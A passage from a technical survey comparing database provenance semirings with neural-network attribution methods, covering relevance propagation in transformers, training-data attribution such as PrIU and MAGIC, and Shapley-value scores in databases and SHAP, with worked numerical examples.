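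The database guarantees apply only after Θ has labelled the edges. From then on, the backward pass is a positive computation in the chosen semiring, and putting tokens on the edges would give a symbolic record that could be evaluated with any set of labels. But Θ can't be a homomorphism in the three new instances, because real values can be negative, so one can't translate finished real-valued relevances into Boolean ones.

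A further difference from databases is that the semiring combines shares of a finished computation, whereas database provenance follows the computation itself. The three-input neuron shows why this matters for deletion. Let p, q and r stand for the presence of the inputs that contribute 3, −2 and 1, and apply ReLU to the sum. The Boolean instance gives "p or r". Running the neuron on every subset shows that its output is positive exactly when

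p or (r and not q).

The two expressions disagree when only the first input is missing. The sum is then −1 and the neuron outputs 0, but "p or r" is still true. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because the second input can only appear in the correct expression with a "not".

### Relevance in transformers

Groudiev and colleagues leave transformers to future work, and cite AttnLRP as evidence that LRP can scale to them. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, propagate real numbers, so their results bear on the shares and not on the semirings. They need a rule for each operation that is not a weighted sum:

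| Operation | Rule for passing relevance back |
|---|---|
| Activation function | unchanged |
| Product of two input-dependent numbers | half to each |
| Normalisation | unchanged, with the divisor treated as a constant |
| Softmax | score i receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ) |

In the softmax rule, xᵢ is a raw score, sᵢ is the resulting attention weight and Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight. Some earlier versions of LRP for transformers passed no relevance through the MLP blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

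The earlier attention head has weights ¾ and ¼ and values 4 and 8, so its two positions contribute 3 and 2 to the output of 5. The product rule splits each contribution equally between the value and the weight, giving each 1.5 at the first position and 1 at the second. If the raw scores behind the weights are 1.10 and 0, the softmax rule gives them relevances of −0.41 and 0. The values and scores together then receive only 2.09 of the original 5. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a constant term, because softmax produces positive weights even when every score is 0, and they count that relevance as preserved.

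Adding 1 to both scores changes their relevances under this rule to −0.79 and 0.38, even though the attention weights and the head's output stay the same.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by replacing words from most to least relevant, then from least to most, and measuring the area between the two curves. For next-word prediction with LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93. CP-LRP, an earlier method that treats attention weights as constants, scored 7.85, and input times gradient scored 0.18. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) also found that LRP did best in a perturbation test on three models of gene activity. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules during text generation to reduce false statements.

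An attribution can pass these tests by ranking the inputs correctly, without predicting the effect of each deletion. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a faithful attribution must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance. The model's training must also have covered that kind of intervention, which rules out altered inputs that the model never learned to handle.

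*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares relevances with the effects of deletions. On sentences from film reviews, AttnLRP's relevances for a BERT model had an average correlation of 0.22 with the effects of removing single words, against 0.52 for CP-LRP, but AttnLRP did slightly better in a ranking test on the same data. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. The study covers only BERT and a small attention network, and its method of masking words may itself create unusual inputs.

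You et al. also found that the product rule, which splits relevance equally between two factors, gives different results depending on how a longer product is grouped. If x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, the product is 24. Computing it as (x₁x₂)x₃ gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. Deleting any one input lowers the output by 24. With tokens p, q and r, the provenance record is pqr⊗24 for either grouping, because the semiring's multiplication is associative, and it correctly predicts the effect of every deletion. In two small attention networks that computed the same function with different groupings, AttnLRP's relevances had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other and close to zero with the effects of deletion.

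Conservation can also fail unnoticed. *Revisiting LRP* reports that earlier methods for transformers lose relevance because they ignore positional encodings, the numbers that represent each word's position in a text. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extended AttnLRP to image models that merge neighbouring patches as they go deeper. Falling back on ordinary gradients where no rule existed made relevance either drop to exactly zero or grow several times over. They instead sort these models' operations into four types, each with a rule that conserves relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also avoids writing rules for each new architecture, by running LRP on the computation graph that backpropagation uses.

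The broken maps in Nishankar and colleagues' experiments still highlighted the right objects, so they passed the usual test of whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. A fixed blob in the middle of the picture, placed without using the image, also did well on this test when objects were large and central. Groudiev and colleagues judged the castle maps from the semiring experiments by eye, which could also fail to reveal a broken map.

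## Tracing a trained model to its training examples

The methods covered so far start from a network's finished weights. Tracing an output to training examples means carrying a token for each example through every step of training. The training run corresponds to the query, and the examples correspond to the source rows. In *PrIU*, Wu and colleagues did this for linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than neural networks. They wanted to help people who find bad examples in a training set get the model that training would have produced without them.

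### Two steps of training with tokens

Linear regression predicts a number y as a weighted sum of features x. Training looks for the weights with the smallest average squared error, usually by gradient descent, which moves the weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the error. With one feature, one weight w and N examples, a step is

w ← w − c·Σ xᵢ(xᵢw − yᵢ), where c = 2η/N

and η sets the step size. (The version in *PrIU* also shrinks w slightly at each step, which doesn't affect the argument.) Both xᵢ and yᵢ carry the token pᵢ, and every term multiplies two of them, so the annotated step is

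w ← (1 − c·Σ pᵢ²xᵢ²)·w + c·Σ pᵢ²xᵢyᵢ.

Apart from the division by N, this contains only sums and products.

Take two examples, x = 1, y = 2 with token p, and x = 2, y = 2 with token q, and start from w = 0. The records after one and two steps are

w₁ = c(2p² + 4q²)

w₂ = c(4p² + 8q²) − c²(2p⁴ + 12p²q² + 16q⁴).

With η = 0.1, setting tokens to 0 and adjusting c to the number of examples left gives the following weights. Training from scratch on the remaining examples produces the same weights.

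| Examples kept | c | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| first only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| second only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

The adjustment of c matters. Leaving it at 0.1 after deleting the second example would give 0.38 instead of 0.72.

A joint term, 12p²q², appears after two steps, because each example's correction in the second step depends on where the other example moved the weight in the first step. The degree rises by two with every step. One of the regressions in *PrIU* ran for 2,000 steps, so its full record would have terms of degree 4,000.

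### Cached sums in place of polynomials

For each step of the original run, PrIU stores two sums over the examples used in that step, Σxᵢ² and Σxᵢyᵢ, instead of writing out these polynomials. In the worked example, the sums are 5 and 6. Deleting the second training example subtracts 4 from each, which leaves 1 and 2, and each step becomes w ← (1 − c)w + 2c. Starting from 0 with c = 0.2, this gives 0.4 and then 0.72, as in the table.

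With m features, the first sum becomes an m × m matrix, Σxᵢxᵢᵀ, which holds the summed products of every pair of features. The tokens justify the subtraction, but by this stage the software stores ordinary matrices instead of tokens, and it rereads the raw data for the examples it has to subtract.

So PrIU reruns the training, but each step can take less computation. Training usually processes a *mini-batch* of B examples at each step instead of the whole dataset. If a deletion removes ΔB of them, an ordinary step takes on the order of (B − ΔB)·m operations, where m is the number of features, and a PrIU step takes on the order of m² + ΔB·m. PrIU therefore saves time when batches are large and there are few features. When a batch has fewer examples than there are features, PrIU compresses the matrix to its r strongest directions, which replaces the m² term with rm.

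PrIU-opt, an optimised version, is for data with few features. It approximates the mini-batch steps with steps over the whole dataset and works along the eigenvectors of the matrix, where each repeated step is multiplication by a number. It assumes that a deletion leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so its error bound grows with the size of the deleted data.

### Counting repeated use

Gradient descent is useful only if the weights converge. Wu and colleagues prove that the weights' provenance record need not converge even when the weights do. They define an annotated expression as convergent if the number attached to each product of tokens converges.

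A single example with x = 1 and y = 1 shows how this fails. Starting from w = 0, the record after t steps is

w = 1 − (1 − cp²)ᵗ.

With c = ½ and p = 1, the weight is 0.999 after ten steps and keeps approaching 1. But the coefficient of p² is t/2, so it grows from 5 after ten steps to 10 after twenty, while the coefficient of p⁴ goes from −11.25 to −47.5. The coefficients keep growing in magnitude because training uses the same example at each step and the record includes every use. The weight still approaches 1 because the positive and negative terms almost entirely cancel.

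Setting p² = p fixes this by recording whether a result used a training example but not how often. In the example, all the terms then merge into one, p⊗0.999. Wu and colleagues prove that under this rule the annotated weights converge in expectation (on average over the random choice of mini-batches), given the usual conditions for the plain weights to converge. As with the squared neuron earlier, the rule keeps deletions exact but can no longer handle partial changes.

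### Logistic regression and its straight pieces

Logistic regression predicts one of two classes, labelled 1 and −1. Its gradient step multiplies each example's contribution by

f(z) = 1 − 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = yᵢxᵢw.

When z is large and positive, the model already classifies the example correctly and confidently, so f is close to 0 and the example barely changes the weight. Because f uses an exponential and a division, it falls outside the semiring framework.

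PrIU therefore replaces the curve by straight pieces. It cuts the range from −20 to 20 into a million intervals and uses a line az + b on each. Outside the range it uses a constant. The step becomes

w ← w + (η/N)·Σ pᵢ²(aᵢxᵢ²w + bᵢyᵢxᵢ),

which has the same form as in linear regression, so caching and subtraction work as before.

The coefficients aᵢ and bᵢ depend on the interval that z falls into, and PrIU takes them from the original run on all the examples. A deletion changes the weights and may move z to another interval, but PrIU keeps using the old line. This is also freezing, but it is gentler than freezing a ReLU gate because the line matches both the height and the slope of the curve. For example, the line at z = 0 is about 0.5 − 0.25z. If a deletion moves z to 1, the line gives 0.25 and the true value is 0.27. If z moves to 4, the line gives −0.5 and the true value is 0.02, so the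 example now pushes the weight in the wrong direction.

Two error bounds make this precise. Let Δx be the width of an interval, here 0.00004. With all examples present, the expected weights differ from the true ones by at most the order of (Δx)². After deleting Δn of n examples, the bound is of the order of

(Δn/n)·Δx + (Δn/n)² + (Δx)².

With such narrow intervals, the middle term dominates for all but tiny deletions. This term is 0.0001 when 1% of the examples are deleted and 0.04 when 20% are. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they show how the error grows but not how large it is.

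### Speed and memory

Wu and colleagues compared PrIU with retraining from scratch on the remaining examples. For small deletions the speed-ups varied a lot:

| Task | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, 18 features | up to two orders of magnitude |
| Logistic regression on forest data, 54 features, mini-batches of 10,000 | about 23 times |
| The same data, mini-batches of 200 | about 6 times |
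| Logistic regression on CIFAR-10 images, 3,072 features | about 2.6 times |
| Logistic regression on sparse text data, 47,236 features | about 10% |

PrIU gained little speed on sparse data because it doesn't cache compressed matrices there, since they would no longer be sparse. The reported times exclude collecting provenance during the original training run. That seems fair for someone who tries many deletions on one model, but less so for someone who needs only one.

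PrIU also uses more memory than retraining, at most five times as much on most datasets but about 34 times as much on CIFAR-10. Its cache grows with the number of steps.

Even with 20% of the examples deleted, the updated models had exactly the same validation accuracy as the retrained ones. On one dataset this is weak evidence, since both models scored 53% on a two-class task, close to guessing. Comparing the weights is a better test. The cosine similarity between updated and retrained weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was at least 0.979 in every logistic regression that the researchers compared at this deletion rate.

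### Influence functions

An *influence function* is the older way to estimate the effect of a deletion, and it takes less computation. It gives each example an adjustable weight, normally 1, and computes how fast the model's output changes as that weight changes. The predicted effect of deleting several examples is the sum of their individual predicted effects.

The two-step example shows what this loses. If we hold c at 0.1 and treat p² and q² as the adjustable weights, w₂ changes at a rate of 0.24 for the first example and 0.36 for the second.

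| Deleted | Predicted w₂ | True w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| first example | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| second example | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| both | 0.30 | 0 |

Using gradients to estimate the effect of deleting inputs produces the same error. A rate of change measured at the full dataset gives the wrong effect for squared and joint terms.

Wu and colleagues extended an influence-function method designed for single examples to large deletions. The extended method ran up to ten times faster than PrIU-opt but produced much worse models. After 20% of the examples were deleted from a heartbeat dataset, PrIU-opt and retraining both reached 82.8% accuracy, while the influence-function model reached 74.3%. Its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with those of the retrained model.

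By contrast, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes influence functions as near-perfect for models like these, whose loss is *convex* (roughly, bowl-shaped with no false minima). The two claims probably concern different kinds of deletion. In the *PrIU* test, the researchers had deliberately corrupted the deleted examples by rescaling them, so removing them changed the model far more than removing ordinary examples would. The test is realistic for data cleaning, where the goal is to delete bad examples, but it provides little evidence about small random deletions.

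### From regression to deep networks

*PrIU* ends with the hope that its methods would lead to solutions for deep neural networks. The next attempt, *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020), came within months and did not use the annotations. It stores the weights and the gradient at every step of the original run, then retraces the run after a deletion. At most steps, it estimates the gradient over all the examples by correcting the stored gradient for how far the weights have drifted, then subtracts the exact gradients of the deleted examples. Every few steps, it computes the full gradient exactly to keep the errors small.

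The correction needs the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights. DeltaGrad approximates its effect from differences it computed at earlier steps. For strongly convex losses, the error shrinks faster than the fraction of examples deleted. On logistic regression, DeltaGrad ran up to 6.5 times faster than retraining.

DeltaGrad made retraining a two-layer ReLU network with 300 hidden neurons only about 1.4 times faster. Because the network's loss isn't convex, DeltaGrad computed the first quarter of the steps exactly and then every second one. These exact steps make up five eighths of the run, which limits the speed-up to 1.6 times even if the other steps take no time. For a deeper network, the researchers kept pre-trained layers fixed and trained only the last one. They left a theory for non-convex models to future work.

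Later work on deep networks mostly improved the derivatives instead. MAGIC computes the influence function exactly by backpropagating from the output through every training update to the weight of each example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the result a metagradient and notes that one metagradient gives predictions for every subset of the training data. A provenance polynomial also covers every subset, but a metagradient has only one number per example, so its predictions are additive and approximate. Each output also needs its own backward pass, which takes about as much compute as training.

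### How well the predictions agree with retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers pick random subsets of the training data, retrain a model on each, and compute the rank correlation between the outputs predicted by the method and the actual outputs. This is a weaker form of the deletion test from database provenance, because it checks only the ranking of the outputs.

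Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% portions of the training data. It scored 0.96 on an image classifier, where earlier methods scored 0.25, and 0.97 on the language model Gemma-2B, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also about the right size without rescaling.

In their paper on *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap. They fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times.

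| Method | What it differentiates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | the run, cut into a few segments with constant gradients | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | the loss at the final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | the loss at the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC has three limitations. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random starting weights and the order of the data, so they predicted how one particular run would have gone. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes to the examples' weights don't change the gradient abruptly. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, though a smooth counterpart often exists. Finally, MAGIC requires access to the training run, so people who download a finished model can apply the method only to their own fine-tuning.

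Random 1% deletions are also an easy test for an additive method, because redundancy between two examples matters most when both are removed, and that happens in about one subset in 10,000.

Unless training randomness is fixed, part of the output depends on chance, which no attribution can predict. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that, for a typical test image in the CIFAR-10 dataset, chance caused about 3.4 times as much variance in the output as the choice of training subset did. By their formula, even a perfect predictor of the average outcome would correlate at only about 0.48 with single retrained models, and 0.77 with averages over five. Low scores therefore partly reflect noise in the test.

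In their own GPT-2 experiment, EK-FAC scored 0.464. They averaged the attributions over ten models and the retrained outputs over five runs, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.257 in the table.

The rankings can still be useful. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text related to biosecurity and used MAGIC to find the tokens (pieces of text) that helped it most on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

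### Polynomials fitted to retrained models

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) bring back the joint terms by a different method in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. They use the exact polynomial over deletions that exists for any function, with one 0/1 variable for each group of training examples. They retrain on some subsets of these groups and fit the polynomial to the outcomes, rather than carrying tokens through training.

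That is feasible only if the polynomial has a short description. Suppose answering a question takes one fact, found in groups p and q, and another, found in groups r and s. Then the model answers correctly when

(p + q − pq)(r + s − rs) = 1.

This expression expands to nine terms that combine up to four groups, but it is short when written as a product. Heidari and colleagues restrict their polynomials to such compact forms and let any number of groups interact.

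In one experiment, small transformers were trained on subsets of 24 groups of training examples, which taught overlapping or complementary facts. An additive model fitted to the results from 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets predicted the other outcomes with a normalised squared error of 0.669. The best model reduced this to 0.071. It also roughly halved the error in predicting what happens when every source of a needed fact is removed, where additive scores should do worst.

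This task was designed to have strong interactions. For the language model Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on facts about sport and music, joint terms raised the share of variance explained only from 0.58 to 0.67. On a news-classification task the gains were small, and simpler models did better across the range of sample sizes. So it isn't clear how much the joint terms matter in ordinary training. The method also treats whole groups of examples as sources, because retraining often enough to cover individual examples would take too much computation.

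### Provenance networks

*Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis, 2025) describes an image classifier with a second output that identifies a training example. During training, the correct answer for this output is each image's own position in the dataset. For a new image, the output identifies a training image that resembles it. This is a different meaning of "provenance" from the one used in database provenance semirings.

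On handwritten digits, one version classified 99.1% of test images correctly and recovered the position of 98.2% of its training images. This can help people find mislabelled data or check whether an image was in the training set. But the method has no provenance tokens to set to 0, and its training objective doesn't measure how the prediction would change without the named example. A similar image may have had little effect on the prediction, especially if the dataset contains many others like it.

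### Source rows behind the training examples

A training example is often a row in the result of a query. Suppose a bank joins a table of loan applications with a table of customers and trains a model on the result. One customer, whose row has the token r, made two applications, with tokens p and q. The two training examples have the annotations pr and qr, and deleting the customer's row removes both.

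Database provenance covers data preparation exactly, as long as the preparation uses only positive queries. It also connects directly to PrIU, because replacing an example's token with pr throughout the training record is a homomorphism, so the result is a record of the model in terms of the bank's original rows. Other common preparation steps fit less well. Filling a missing value with the column's average, or rescaling a column by its standard deviation, makes every example depend on every row and requires division.

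Karlaš and colleagues use such annotations in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (2022) to score source rows by their effect on the finished model. They avoid tracking gradient descent by replacing the real model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by a vote among the most similar training examples. This lets them compute the scores in polynomial time for several kinds of pipeline. The scores are exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier, so their accuracy for the real model depends on how similarly the two models respond when training data is removed.

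## From an algebraic record to one number per source

Karlaš and colleagues compute a single score for each source row, and most attribution methods report results in that form. A provenance polynomial contains more information, and the semiring laws don't determine how to reduce it to one number per source. In the squared neuron's record, 36p² − 48pq + 16q², one could assign the joint term's coefficient of −48 entirely to p, split it equally between p and q, or split it in proportion to 36 and 16, so choosing among these requires a further principle.

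### The Shapley value

The usual principle comes from game theory. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together, given the amount v(S) that each subset S would earn alone, with v = 0 for the empty set. For attribution, the players are the sources, and v(S) is the output with only S present minus the output with no sources. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, adapt Shapley's proof to show that exactly one rule satisfies these four axioms:

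- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group without them get the same share.
- **Null player:** a player who never changes what a group earns gets 0.
- **Linearity:** if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two.
- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to what the whole group earns.

The rule lets the players join one at a time in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average change in earnings when that player joins. With n players,

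φ(a) = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain a.

A provenance polynomial gives a shorter way to compute the Shapley values. Deletions only set tokens to 0 or 1, so we can replace p² with p and get 36p − 48pq + 16q. By linearity, we can treat each term as a separate game. In the game −48pq, every other source is a null player, p and q are symmetric, and their shares must add up to −48, so each gets −24. In general, a term with k different tokens gives each of them 1/k of its coefficient. The Shapley values are therefore 36 − 24 = 12 for x₁ and 16 − 24 = −8 for x₂, which add up to the output of 4. Averaging over random orders gives the same result. x₁ raises the output by 36 if it joins first and lowers it from 16 to 4 if it joins second, and the average of 36 and −12 is 12.

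The half rule in relevance patching also gives 12 and −8 here. For a single bilinear layer without constants and with absent inputs set to zero, halving input times gradient always gives the exact Shapley values. For longer products such as 2 · 3 · 4, the half rule no longer matches the Shapley values, and its result depends on how the factors are grouped. The record pqr⊗24 has only one term, so each source's Shapley value is 8.

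*The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) works through a database example in which four authors' papers have 40 citations in total. Alice wrote two papers alone, with 20 citations combined. Cathy wrote one alone, with 12, and another with Bob and David, with 8. A paper counts if at least one of its authors is in the table, so deleting Bob doesn't change the total. But Bob and David each have a Shapley value of 8/3, a third of the joint paper's citations. Alice's value is 20 and Cathy's is 12 + 8/3. If the query instead returns the citation count of the most-cited paper, which is Alice's with 18, her value is 10. It falls to 6 if the joint paper's citations rise from 8 to 16, even though her own papers haven't changed.

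Shapley values preserve sums but not products. For example, the records pq and p + q − pq both give p and q a value of ½ each. Multiplying by p, with p² = p, leaves the first record unchanged but reduces the second to p, which gives p a value of 1 and q a value of 0. Since records with equal Shapley values can have different values at the next step, Shapley values cannot be passed exactly from layer to layer. An exact method has to compute the whole polynomial before dividing the output among the sources.

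### Responsibility and derivatives

*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) defines an earlier score for databases, called responsibility. A row's responsibility for an answer is 1/(1 + m), where m is the smallest number of other rows one must delete before deleting this row removes the answer. In the paper's example, a query for the genres of films by directors named Burton unexpectedly returns "Musical". The top-ranked rows include three different directors named Burton, which shows that the query was ambiguous, and *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's only musical.

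One can also differentiate the polynomial with respect to each token. The table compares the three scores, computed after replacing p² with p, and lists the score for p first.

| Record | Shapley value | Responsibility | Derivative at p = q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pq | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| p + q − pq | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| 36p − 48pq + 16q | 12, −8 | ½, ½ | −12, −32 |

Responsibility requires a yes-or-no answer, so the last row is based on whether the output is above 0. The output is above 0 whenever at least one input is present, so this test is an OR of the two inputs and discards all sizes and signs.

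Each derivative in the table is exactly how much adding one source changes the output when the other is already present, because the record is linear in each token once the squares are gone. (With the squares, the derivatives in the last row would be 24 and −16.) The derivatives in the table distinguish AND from OR, but they add up to 2, 0 and −44 instead of the outputs 1, 1 and 4. The Shapley values add up to the outputs but are the same for AND and OR, so someone who sees ½ and ½ for the two sentences that state a person's birthplace cannot tell whether deleting one would destroy the answer.

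The two scores are closely related. If p and q rise together from 0 to 1, the derivative of the last record with respect to p averages 36 − 48·½ = 12, which is the Shapley value. Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, averages the network's gradient along such a line. It keeps the exponents, so for a record p²q it gives ⅔ and ⅓, whereas the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Evaluating the derivative with every source set to ½ gives the Banzhaf index, which averages a source's effect over all subsets of the other sources with equal weight. For pqr⊗24 the index is 6 per source, which adds up to 18 rather than 24.

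Responsibility can also miss differences that Shapley values show. Deutch, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering*, ask whether one can fly from the USA to France with at most one connection. Their data contain one direct flight, two flights to London, two from London to France, and a pair of flights that connect in Munich. Either flight to London can be combined with either flight onward. All seven flights have a responsibility of ¼, but their Shapley values are about 0.41 for the direct flight, 0.11 for each London flight and 0.08 for each Munich flight.

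### What the axioms leave open

Bienvenu and colleagues argue that the uniqueness theorem doesn't settle which score to use for yes-or-no answers. Researchers usually code these answers as 1 and 0. Linearity then has no sensible meaning, because two true answers add up to 2, which no yes-or-no query can return. Efficiency fixes the sum of the scores at 1, so adding one relevant row changes the scores of the others. Both axioms make more sense for numerical outputs, such as a network's logits.

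Their alternative starts from the minimal supports of an answer, the sets of rows that are sufficient to produce it and contain no smaller sufficient set. A row's score is the sum of 1/|M| over the minimal supports M that contain it. The two rows still score ½ each in the AND example, but they now score 1 each in the OR example. This score is also a Shapley value, of the game where v(S) is the number of minimal supports in S. In the OR example, it divides p + q, the number of ways to reach the answer, instead of p + q − pq, which is 1 if the answer exists and 0 otherwise. The axioms therefore determine the shares only after someone has chosen which quantity to divide.

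For any fixed union of conjunctive queries (the positive queries), computing the alternative score takes polynomial time in the size of the database. This requires that adding a row never removes an answer, which is false for networks with negative weights.

### Exact scores in databases

Equal sharing is easy once the polynomial is written out, but a polynomial may have 2ⁿ − 1 terms. Livshits and colleagues studied yes-or-no queries that join tables but never join a table with itself, and found exactly which of them avoid this much computation. The shares are easy to compute for a query that asks whether an author in the table has a publication. If the query also requires the publication to appear in a citations table, computing them exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

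The difference is whether the query is *hierarchical*, meaning that for any two variables outside its answer, the sets of tables that mention them are disjoint or one contains the other. The harder query is not hierarchical, because the author's name links the author and publication tables, while the paper's title links the publication and citation tables. These sets overlap, but neither contains the other. Computing the scores takes polynomial time for hierarchical queries and is hard for all others in this class. The same division holds for sums over such queries. Averaging over random orders approximates the scores efficiently, with a guaranteed bound on the relative error, even for the hard queries.

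Deutch and colleagues connected the problem to probabilistic databases, where each row is present with some probability. They proved that if one can efficiently compute the probability of a yes-or-no answer, one can also efficiently compute its Shapley values. *A Unifying Algorithm for Hierarchical Queries* (Abo Khamis, Comer and colleagues, 2025) gives one algorithm that solves both problems for hierarchical queries, using a different pair of operations for each. Each pair forms a "2-monoid", which, unlike a semiring, doesn't require one operation to distribute over the other. Probabilities need this looser structure because the chance that at least one of two independent events happens is a + b − ab, where a and b are their probabilities, and multiplication doesn't distribute over this operation.

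The practical method computes Shapley values from provenance. ProvSQL records how the answer depends on the rows, and a compiler turns this record into a circuit like those that Shi and colleagues compiled from binary networks. Computing the Shapley values then takes polynomial time in the size of the circuit. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) notes that this method makes no additional queries tractable in theory, but it lets people use existing tools.

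Deutch and colleagues tested 40 queries, only four of them hierarchical, on two databases of more than a gigabyte each. Given the provenance, exact computation finished within 2.5 seconds for 98.67% of the 95,636 answers from a film database and 83.83% of the 167 from a business benchmark. With a limit of one hour for each step, it failed for 38 of the film answers and 26 of the business ones. In all but one of these failures, compilation ran out of memory.

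When exact computation takes too long or fails, CNF Proxy can be used instead. It writes the provenance as a list of conditions that must all hold, and averages the conditions instead of multiplying them. Linearity then makes the scores easy to compute. The comparison below covers answers with known exact values.

| Method | Median time | Average share of the true top five found |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling random orders | 79 ms | 95.5% |
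| Kernel SHAP, a sampling method from machine learning | 127 ms | 96.1% |
| CNF Proxy | 0.7 ms | 98.9% |

CNF Proxy has no guarantee, however. In the flight example it gives the direct flight a score of 0, although that flight matters most.

*Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering* (2025) reports an approach that is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier systems and handles some totals, but it leaves averages and negation to future work. *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) uses finer versions of the hierarchical condition to classify aggregate queries.

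### Exact scores for neural networks

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies the same rule to the features of a model's input. In one common version, v(S) uses the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others are drawn from a distribution, such as the training data. For the squared neuron, replacing missing inputs with 0 gave attributions of 12 and −8. Replacing them with 1 gives 12 and −9, and averaging the model's outputs over the two baselines gives 12 and −8.5.

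Some baseline is unavoidable if the scores must add up to the model's output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that always outputs the same non-zero number. No feature affects the output, so every score should be 0, but without a baseline they would have to add up to that number. In a provenance record, that number is the constant term, which has no source token.

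Exact SHAP is hard to compute even for models much simpler than those in current use. According to *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, it is intractable for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) uses the efficiency axiom to prove hardness for recurrent ReLU networks that output 0 or 1. With a uniform baseline, the scores for an input add up to the network's output minus the fraction of all inputs for which it outputs 1. If the network outputs 0 for an input whose scores add up to 0, it never outputs 1. Computing the scores would therefore settle whether the network ever outputs 1, which is an NP-hard question.

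The tractable models have a structure that makes it possible to sum over all combinations of inputs without listing them, by using the distributive law. A *tensor train* stores a model's outputs as a product of small matrices, one per input, where the value of each input selects its matrix. Summing the matrices at each position and then multiplying the results gives the sum over all combinations. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* extends this method to SHAP, including the weights in Shapley's formula. With enough parallel processors, the computation time grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Decision trees, ensembles of trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks can all be converted into tensor trains. For more general tensor networks, exact SHAP is again as hard as counting the solutions of a formula.

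Binarized networks can be converted too, in time that grows with R^W, where W is the network's width and R is the largest number of inputs that must agree before a neuron outputs 1. With R = 5, the factor is about 390,000 for width 8 and about 10⁷⁰ for width 100. Exact scores can therefore be computed for small or specially structured networks, but large ones require sampling or approximation.

### Different models with the same scores

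Exact scores may still fail to answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

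A model with one feature shows the problem. Under completeness, the feature's score must equal the model's output at x minus its output at the baseline. In all the models below, that score is 1 at x = 1 with a baseline of 0.

| Model | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|
| x | output rises |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) | no change |
| 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − ½) | output falls |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any score and any local behaviour. They assume that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of x in question, and that the possible models can combine the chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood with two linear pieces outside it, as ReLU networks can. Under these assumptions, no test based only on the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at whether raising a feature raises the output, or whether the feature matters locally at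 all. The gradient is enough to settle both questions for sufficiently small changes.

This is a worst-case result, but the experiments suggest that the problem also arises in trained networks. On eight datasets, with ten trained networks each, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions when a feature varied by up to 10% of its range. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

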